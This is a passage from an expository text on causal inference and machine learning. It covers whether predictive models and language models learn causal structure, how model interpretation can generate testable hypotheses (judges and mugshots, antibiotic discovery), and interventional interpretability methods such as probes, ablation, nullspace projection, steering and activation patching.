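Transition probabilities describe what actions do, which is causal knowledge, but they leave out some of the causal structure. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities are almost always just as compatible with Y affecting X. An agent could pursue any goal without knowing which is true, but if someone intervened on X alone, the agent would need to know which variable affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing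 new goals. Their proof covers only fully observable environments, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of their environment.

### Causal knowledge in text

Language models are trained to predict the next word in text, and much of that text is about causes. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a possible "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. Under the theorem, causal conclusions require causal assumptions, but the training data might already contain them. For example, a model trained on measurements of altitude and temperature would have to infer which affects the other, whereas an encyclopedia used as training data may state it.

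Another of their examples is the correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head. National wealth is a plausible common cause, but a regression on the two sets of figures could not distinguish a shared cause from an effect of chocolate. A language model could give the right answer if its training text included articles explaining the correlation.

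Zečević and colleagues conclude that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are probably reciting causal statements from their training data. Such a model would also recite false statements, which could explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When they tested the models of the time, they found them weak even at reciting causal statements.

The worry about false statements is a good one, but reciting a true statement may still count as causal knowledge. Zečević and colleagues themselves call a model "causal" with respect to a question if it can give the correct interventional answer, wherever that answer came from. Most people know that smoking causes lung cancer only because someone told them. The more important limitation is that recitation cannot answer a question about a system that nobody has described.

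### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, studied a case where recitation would not help. They generated systems of five variables, each with a new causal graph. An expert program intervened on every variable in turn, worked out the graph, and then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable most. A neural network learned passively, by training to predict the expert's actions.

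In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was on the strongest causal path to E, and the network had to carry out its own experiments and then raise E. Its results were close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of four simpler strategies did. Two of these strategies repeated or adapted whichever earlier action had seemed to work best, and two relied on correlations. The network had therefore learned a method of finding causes that worked for a link it had never seen. Further tests showed that it needed to intervene in the new system, not just observe it.

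Another version had ten variables and a cue showing which five were relevant. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that set had never come up in training.

Explanations could also supply information that the rewards did not. In one task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not indicate which feature mattered. Some networks also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the three features later appeared on different objects, those networks chose objects by shape.

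Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of using experiments to find which feature of an object earned a reward. The answer in these examples was always one of two features. The model could then solve new cases where the answer was a third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

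Pearl argued that a system which only fits observed data stays on the associational rung, whatever its training objective. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passively received data need not be observational. Someone who only reads a scientific paper still learns the results of its experiments. Text on the internet also contains many reports of people changing something and seeing what happened.

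This answers the claim that language models can only repeat causal facts, but it does not show how often they do more. The graphs were small and had no feedback loops, the networks could try every relevant intervention, and the demonstrations came from an expert. A model that has learned how to experiment still has to run the experiment. If it has only a table of old hospital records, it faces the same confounding as a human analyst.

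### Predicting orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also implies what would happen if, say, the sun were heavier. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

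Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn this easily. Its force predictions were poor. They used software to search for a formula that fitted the predicted force strengths, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not include distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

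The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no influence on its orbit, so it might seem unfair to expect the network to predict these forces. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the further training, so that the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the search still produced an incorrect force, proportional to m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance.

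They also ran a small test on three leading language models of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. Language models are trained on a lot of text about physics, so being able to state Newton's law may not be enough to recognise where it applies.

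In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's failure partly to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

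When the network used 100 past positions of a planet, the researchers could read the dimensions of its elliptical orbit off the network's activations almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only two positions, the reverse was true. Two are enough in Newtonian mechanics because a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity. The network that used 100 positions still predicted better, so choosing the more accurate model would have meant choosing Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. The researchers had themselves added the restriction to two positions, as an assumption about physics.

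Their task was also easier in one respect, because the sun's mass was the same in every simulation. The force they looked for therefore depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as an input. The network in the earlier experiment had to allow for suns of different masses.

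## Taking causal hypotheses from a predictive model and testing them

A model that cannot settle a causal question may still help a scientist decide which causal questions to test. Lipton put this forward as a hope, but it can be spelled out as an argument:

1. The model predicts the outcome well.
2. It does so by using structure in the data.
3. Interpreting the model reveals that structure.
4. The features this reveals are more likely to include causes than features picked at random.
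5. Experiments can then separate the causes from the rest.

If all this is true, interpreting the model saves experiments, even though the model itself has learned only associations.

### From accuracy to structure

A model may not have to predict very well to be a source of new hypotheses. It only needs to predict new cases better than existing knowledge can. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, drew hypotheses from a network that predicted judges' decisions from photographs with an AUC of 0.625, where 0.5 is chance. Networks that tell dogs from cats can reach 0.99, but human decisions are noisy, and Freiesleben and colleagues point out that large errors may only mean that the inputs carry little information about the outcome.

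Success on new cases is also the main reason to think that a model is using real structure. People who look for patterns by eye often find coincidences. Suppose each case has 100 yes-or-no features, only one of which determines the outcome. Two cases with different outcomes will differ on about 50 features, so someone who picks one of those differences at random has about a 2 per cent chance of being right. A pattern that still holds in thousands of cases that were not used in training is unlikely to be a coincidence. It may still be due to a proxy or a confounder, because these also produce patterns that hold in new cases.

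It is harder to be sure that interpretation reveals the structure. Anyone can read the weights in a linear model, but if two inputs are highly correlated, training on a fresh sample can move most of the weight from one to the other while the predictions hardly change. For images, researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used maps looked much the same after they randomised the network's parameters, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned.

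Sometimes interpretation produces nothing. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could. The result suggests that knees have painful defects that medicine does not yet understand, but the researchers could not tell what the defects were.

### What a screen is worth

We can expect some of the features a model uses to be causes, because a feature that affects the outcome will normally be associated with it, unless some other influence happens to cancel the effect. Most features on a long list have no such association, but plenty of non-causes do, so the features the model relies on most will be a mixture of causes and non-causes. The invented numbers below show how useful such a mixture can be.

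Suppose 20 of 1,000 features are causes. A scientist takes the 50 features that matter most to a model's predictions, and 10 of them are causes. An experiment detects the effect of a cause 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive for a non-cause 5 per cent of the time.

| | Testing all 1,000 | Testing the model's top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes tested | 20 | 10 |
| Causes detected | 16 | 8 |
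| Non-causes tested | 980 | 40 |
| False positives | 49 | 2 |
| Share of positives that are causes | 16 of 65, about 25% | 8 of 10, 80% |

Screening makes a positive result much more trustworthy and requires a twentieth as many experiments, but it discards half of the causes before anyone tests them. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept this loss. They note that many true hypotheses do not show up in raw correlations, and that finding those takes background knowledge, such as a theory.

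The benefit depends on how many causes are in the top 50. A random 50 would contain one on average, and about 25 per cent of positive results would be true, the same as with no screening. If the top 50 contained three causes, about half of the positive results would be true. A scientist could also reach 80 per cent without a model by using a stricter test, with a false-positive rate of about 0.4 per cent. But that would take 1,000 experiments, and each would have to be larger to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect.

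These figures also assume that the tests are interventions. Suppose the scientist instead checks the 50 features by looking for the same associations in fresh observational data. If the 40 non-causes are all proxies with real associations, they will pass as often as the causes do. Eight causes and 32 proxies will pass, so causes will make up 20 per cent of the features that pass, the same share as before the check.

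### Mugshots and judges

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected 51,751 cases from Mecklenburg County in North Carolina and trained a network on 22,696 of them to predict the judge's decision from the mugshot alone. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted their article, then repeated the analysis on them and found similar results.

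Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how dominant or trustworthy a face looks, together accounted for only 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions.

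To find out what else the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan turned to a second network that generates realistic faces. With it, they altered each face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail while changing it as little as possible in other ways. The generator kept the altered faces realistic, whereas blending the pixels of two photographs would not have produced a face.

The researchers showed the pairs of altered faces to people recruited online, because they might have read their own ideas into the faces if they had interpreted them themselves. They rewarded participants for correctly guessing which face had the higher predicted chance of jail. At first participants did only slightly better than random guessing, but they improved to nearly 70 per cent accuracy. Many said the difference was that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then made new pairs that did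 not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a wider or heavier face. Both features went with a lower predicted chance of jail.

Other participants rated real mugshots for how well-groomed and how heavy-faced the defendants looked. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society were not familiar with either idea.

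Altering the faces intervened on the network's input, so it gave evidence about what affects the network's prediction. The link between real defendants' faces and judges' decisions is still an association. At the hearing, the judge may hear from police, lawyers and relatives, but the network had none of this information. A defendant with supportive relatives might be better groomed and also have someone to speak for them. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the features were proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty and found no sign that they were, but they could not rule out every confounder.

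They therefore ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge. Each participant saw a criminal record and a mugshot that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. Participants chose jail more often for the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Because the alterations were random, differences between the defendants' records cannot explain this result, although changing a face's apparent grooming may also change other things about it. The participants' choices did not send anyone to jail, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing an effect on real judges is beyond the scope of their article.

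That would require changing what real judges see, or finding a situation where something else has changed it. As an example, Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study by Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, who measured how gender affected orchestra hiring by comparing auditions held behind a screen with auditions held without one.

### Molecules and bacteria

In 2024, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used neural networks to form hypotheses about which parts of a molecule make it an antibiotic. They tested 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and 512 largely stopped it growing. After also measuring how toxic the compounds were to human cells, they trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both results. They then applied the networks to 12,076,365 other compounds.

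For the most promising compounds, an algorithm removed atoms and bonds to find a small part of the molecule that still received a high prediction on its own. The researchers called this part a rationale, and compounds that shared one formed a possible new class of antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were over-represented in these classes. One class worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many standard drugs. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, a compound from this class reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

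Wong also hypothesized that the compounds in this class work by dissipating the proton motive force, an electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need for energy. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, he describes strong evidence that they do this without much damage to human cell membranes.

Unlike the mugshot study, this one used experimental data from the start, because adding a compound to a culture is an intervention. But the networks still learned only associations between parts of molecules and antibacterial activity. The training compounds differed in many ways, so a part that does nothing could look important because it often occurs alongside one that kills bacteria. The tests on cultures and mice intervened with whole compounds and showed that some of them work. A more direct test of a rationale is to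 make versions of the molecule that differ only in that part and see whether they lose their activity.

A 2025 study by Jonathan Stokes and colleagues tested a hypothesis about mechanism in this more direct way. They had found a compound, enterololin, that acts against *E. coli* and related gut bacteria while sparing many others. To find out how, they used DiffDock, a model trained on known structures of proteins with small molecules attached, to predict where the compound would bind. It predicted LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps carry fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane.

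This prediction came from patterns in other proteins and was not yet evidence that binding there killed the bacteria. The researchers grew *E. coli* until it evolved resistance, and found the mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They also intervened on the suspected target directly, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of it. The results fitted the prediction. Nobody had to interpret the model, because its output was already a hypothesis about a mechanism.

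### How much of the model must scientists understand?

Philosophers disagree about whether the opacity of neural networks prevents scientists from using them to learn about the world. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to model.

She starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of counter sit on a checkerboard, and a counter moves to an empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from people's mild preferences about their neighbours, and we can learn this without knowing what program ran the simulation, or whether it ran on a computer. The model doesn't establish that segregation in real cities arises this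 way, and evidence on that came only many years later.

Sullivan thinks the same is true of neural networks, and compares three that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did badly on diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
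- The last predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given a gay and a straight person, with five photographs of each, it identified which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers saw this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which the theory does not explain.

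Grooming also turned up in the mugshot study, where it was a promising result because judges can see how well groomed a defendant is and may react to it. Prenatal hormones, by contrast, do not determine a person's haircut. Whether a feature supports a causal hypothesis therefore depends on the hypothesis as well as on the network.

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty matters, but deny that opacity is harmless. Sullivan had compared a network to software that computes factorials, which a climate scientist can use without knowing how it multiplies. Räz and Beisbart reply that the scientist knows what a factorial is, while nobody has a short description of the function that a trained network computes. Listing the network's output for every input would be impractical, since even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow about 10²³⁶ possible inputs. If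 scientists don't know which features a network uses, they can't tell whether it predicts well for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Reducing link uncertainty therefore involves learning about the network too.

Räz and Beisbart agree that networks can suggest hypotheses, but consider this a weak form of understanding. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding of a model, which comes from explaining the network itself, from understanding with a model, which comes from using the network to explain the world.

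On generating hypotheses, the evidence mostly favours Räz and Beisbart. The knee network was accurate but yielded no specific hypothesis because nobody could tell what it was using. Without the altered faces, the mugshot network would have shown only that something in a face predicts what judges do. Enterololin is an exception, since the model's output was itself a hypothesis. But Sullivan is right that even a full understanding of the mugshot network could not show that grooming affects judges.

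Räz and Beisbart suggest, less convincingly, that a mathematical guarantee of good performance on new cases would make it unlikely that a network relies on spurious correlations. Such guarantees usually assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and asthma did predict survival in that distribution.

### What a model can license about the world

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a way to check in advance whether a model could answer a scientist's question. They distinguish learning about the world from a model from auditing it, in which an auditor who distrusts the model compares it with known facts or legal standards. After the audit, a scientist who trusts the model enough to learn from it should start with a precise question about the world, then ask whether the ideal predictor, together with knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, would be enough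 to answer it. If it would not, no real model can answer the question either.

Laura, the imaginary researcher from their earlier example, wants to know what mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a given grade in Portuguese. A straight line fitted to the Portuguese grades has a mean squared error of 16.0 on test data. A neural network that uses every recorded attribute, such as age and parents' education, reduces this to 8.9. But the network needs all the attributes as inputs, and Laura's question mentions only one. If m(X) is the ideal prediction from all the attributes and X_p is the Portuguese grade, then

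E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p]

Laura can therefore approximate the answer to her question by averaging the network's predictions over the pupils who have a given Portuguese grade.

Causal questions, such as whether better Portuguese teaching would improve pupils' mathematics, generally fail this check. Freiesleben and colleagues allow a few exceptions. If the inputs are causes of the outcome and are causally independent of one another, an input's effect on the prediction is also its effect on the outcome. Other exceptions include cases that meet the back-door criterion and models that stay accurate under interventions, but these require the demanding assumptions described earlier.

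They also advise scientists to use predictive models mainly where inputs are easy to obtain and outcomes are not. Antibiotics fit well, since a computer can store millions of molecular structures, but someone has to grow bacteria to test each one. But they warn scientists against relying on predictions for cases unlike the training data, and new kinds of antibiotic are at least somewhat unlike the known ones.

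### Causal graphs from predictive networks

A scientist might hope to get a whole causal graph from a model instead of a list of features. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman considers methods that look for a small set of structural equations to reproduce a large network's behavior. If the network predicts the climate, the equations might relate carbon dioxide and sea ice to temperature, and would look like a climate theory. Buijsman regards such equations as candidate explanations but expects many to be wrong.

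The errors can come from the model itself, even when the extraction is accurate. An accurate graph of a pneumonia model would include the misleading arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death. Buijsman also cites a climate network whose predictions violate the conservation of energy, so equations that described the network correctly would violate that law too.

Buijsman thinks adding the missing variables may help but cannot fully solve the problem, because a predictive network does not represent how its inputs affect one another. In the earlier example of the runner, a graph taken from the model would have arrows from training and fitness to performance, but none from training to fitness, because the model never had to predict fitness. The graph would therefore leave out the effect training has on performance through fitness.

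Researchers have also built networks specifically to learn causal graphs, but these make mistakes too. Buijsman describes one method that its developers ran 100 times on the same data. It found one true arrow in 54 of the runs and drew it backwards in 35. One false arrow appeared in 95 runs, so a result that recurs across runs can still be wrong. Buijsman advises treating the equations extracted from a predictive network as a starting point and refining them by testing interventions.

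If an experiment is impossible or too expensive, double machine learning can sometimes estimate the effect from observational data. It requires a causal graph that shows which variables are confounders and, like a causal forest, data on the important ones. One model predicts the suspected cause from the confounders, and another predicts the outcome from them. The method then compares the two models' prediction errors. Suppose people with a certain background typically spend 4 weeks on a training course and earn £20,000 a year. If those who spend 6 weeks earn £23,000 on average, the 2 extra weeks are associated with an extra £3,000 a year, or £1,500 for each extra week of training. Combining such comparisons across many backgrounds gives an estimate of the effect of training.

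Buijsman's example is a 2022 study of dispersants, chemicals that disperse oil spills. It used double machine learning to estimate how dispersants affect the speed at which microbes break down the oil. It found that they slowed the breakdown in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water. A laboratory could test this directly by varying the salt and the dispersant in separate tanks.

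## Decoding information from a network and manipulating it

Researchers can also study how a network reaches its outputs by examining its activations. For example, they can record every activation while a language model processes a sentence, then look for signs that the model has identified the subject. But an activation can be associated with a property of the input without affecting the output, just as a barometer's reading is associated with storms without affecting them.

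Suppose one unit in a language model is high when the subject of a sentence is plural and low when it is singular, and every later unit multiplies its value by a weight of zero. We could read the subject's number off that unit, but changing the unit would not change the model's output. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this kind of evidence to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word.

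### Probes and control tasks

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small supervised classifier. To find out whether a layer carries information about parts of speech, for example, they run the network on sentences in which linguists have labelled every word. They record the layer's activations for each word, train the probe to predict the labels from them, and test it on new sentences. The probe learns an association between activations and labels, and training it does not change the network.

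A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

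"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on a control task with randomly assigned ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which computes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26 points. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its score on the real task but lowered its control score to 80.6 per cent.

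Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26 against 31.4 points). The first-layer probes may have been more accurate only because individual words are easier to identify from that layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. Probing also has a problem that no control task can fix. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If the activations preserve the words, a powerful enough probe could do the whole grammatical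 analysis itself. A simple probe measures how easy the information is to extract.

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means only that the information is present in an accessible form. The unit with zero weights would also show high selectivity, even though the network doesn't use its activation.

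### Three conditions for representation

Researchers in machine learning often call any internal activation a representation. Some philosophers reserve the word for states that a system uses in its behaviour, according to *Use and usability* (2026), which compares the concept across several fields. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property:

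- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe is enough to establish the first condition, but the others need interventions. To test whether the system uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that every plausible probe predicts that property with less certainty, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay roughly the same. If the system uses the information, its performance should get worse.

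To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation towards the correct value and checks whether performance improves. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. It may have taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, moving the relevant activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

It is hard to change the information about one property without affecting others, because the same activations carry information about many properties. In another of Harding's examples, BERT fills in the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the difference disappears. But the same change may also have damaged the information about which noun is the subject, and that alone could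 explain the result. Researchers can check for this with further probes, but only for properties they have thought of.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) regards it as redundant for its own purposes. The test that goes with the condition is still valuable, because many kinds of damage make a network perform worse but few arbitrary changes would correct a particular mistake.

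### Ablation

The simplest intervention on a network is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study the effects of brain lesions.

Different ways of removing a contribution can give different results. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 4.8 and 5.2, and the later layers have learned to work with values in that range. Setting it to zero could disrupt everything that follows, even if the small variations don't matter, whereas setting it to its average of 5 removes only the variations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of research on the insides of language models, that the choice of replacement value strongly affects which components appear important.

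If ablating a component does not hurt a network's performance, that is only weak evidence that the component does nothing, because another component may perform the same function. A drop in performance shows that the component matters, but often not what it contributes. Networks usually spread information about one property over many units, and a single unit often carries information about several properties. For example, ablating a unit that helps to track both plurals and past tenses would partly impair the network's ability to track each.

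### Projecting out what a probe finds

Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes a property instead of a unit. It starts with a linear probe. If the property has two values, the probe amounts to a direction w in the space of activations. Its score for an activation h is w·h, the sum of the products of their entries, and the sign of the score decides the label. Take a layer with only two units, and suppose that

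h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8)

The score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is positive, so the probe's answer is "plural". Since w has length 1, subtracting 2.6 times w removes everything that h has in that direction:

h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

The probe's score for h′ is zero, so after the same operation on every activation, its score no longer distinguishes singular from plural words. A new probe may still separate them using another direction, so the researchers train one on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the resulting activations and measure its performance.

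In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT's last layer, which has 768 activations per word. BERT had to identify each word from its activations, and in this test the word was visible in the text. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions. All the accuracies below are percentages.

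| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
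| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe identified where phrases start with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information from BERT did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than removing random directions did.

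The largest drop, which came from removing grammatical relations, is harder to interpret because the removal left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as damaging. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. Its accuracy recovered fully when the labels were the 12 parts of speech, but only to 74 per cent when they were grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed more than the relations.

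Across the six properties, how well a probe could read a property was almost uncorrelated with how much removing it mattered. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. But the result for phrase boundaries shows that a network can contain easily read information at some point without using it from there on.

Removing information from one layer tests only whether the network uses it from that layer onward, because the network may already have used the information in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict and removed phrase boundaries from its middle layers, its predictions got somewhat worse. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, and in some cases later layers recovered part of the information that had been removed from an earlier one.

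The errors can be informative too. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT's predictions for the hidden words "and", "of" and "a" changed in some sentences to "rotate", "say" and "final". Its accuracy fell by 74 points for conjunctions but by only 9 for nouns, perhaps because knowing that a hidden word is a conjunction leaves few words to choose from, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

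### Flipping a feature

Removing information tests whether a network needs it. A more specific test is to replace it with false information and see whether the network makes the expected mistake. In the two-unit example, subtracting 5.2w instead of 2.6w gives (−0.12, −3.16). The score becomes −2.6, so the probe's answer changes to "singular", while the component perpendicular to w stays the same.

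Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used this method to study sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy." The missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater", whereas a verb inside the relative clause "the officers love" would be plural, to agree with "officers". If a model uses information about where the clause ends, it should therefore make more errors when researchers alter its activation at the missing verb to represent that position as inside the clause.

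The researchers trained probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences used the same words in both positions. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies." To keep the probes from picking up information about a verb's number, the researchers put all the verbs in the past tense, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects. The probes gave eight directions for each layer. The researchers then pushed the activation for the missing verb along all eight, towards "inside" or "outside", in one layer at a time.

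The probes were accurate in every layer, but the interventions had the expected effects only in the middle ones. Before the interventions, the probability of choosing the wrong verb form was 8 per cent. Pushing towards "inside" raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase in layer 7 of 12. Pushing towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but there was little room for improvement. Among sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, pushing towards "outside" lowered the probability by up to 16 points.

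Three other results make it unlikely that the interventions simply disrupted the model. Pushing along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. The interventions made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number, as in "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", where the verb is plural either way. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. In smaller versions of BERT, random directions had larger effects, so the evidence from those models is less clear.

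The layers where the intervention had no effect are harder to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that later layers are non-linear and could use the information in a way that linear probes miss. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than a negative result is that it doesn't.

### Steering

Engineers often steer a model, which means changing its activations to control its behaviour, usually by adding a multiple of some direction as the model runs. Adding 2w to (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score from 2.6 to 4.6. The direction may come from a probe or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a small selection of directions out of a long list. Sparse autoencoders can suggest features that nobody thought to look for, but Mueller and colleagues class them as correlational because they only describe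 patterns in the activations.

If adding a direction changes the output as expected, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not use it in normal operation. Suppose a later unit computes the score w·h, where w has length 1, subtracts 10, and replaces negative results with zero. If scores on ordinary text lie between −3 and 3, the unit always outputs zero, so differences between words in this direction don't affect it. Adding 12w would raise the scores to between 9 and 15 and switch the unit on for most words. That could be enough for an engineer who only wanted to change the model's behaviour, but it would not explain anything the model does without steering.

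When testing whether a direction in a network's activations affects its behavior, it helps to add the direction at several strengths, including ones that keep the activations' score along it within its usual range. It also helps to remove the direction. If adding it makes a model more polite and removing it makes the model less polite, we have better evidence that it contributes to the model's ordinary politeness.

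### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids having to choose a direction or an artificial value. It takes an activation from one run of a network and inserts it into another. Millière and Buckner explain it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save all its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved from the France prompt. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

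If "Paris" is much more likely in the third run than in the second, the component carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. For example, if the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the first run, 0.02 in the second and 0.46 in the third, the patch has restored half of the difference between the first two runs. Repeating this for many components shows where the relevant information travels.

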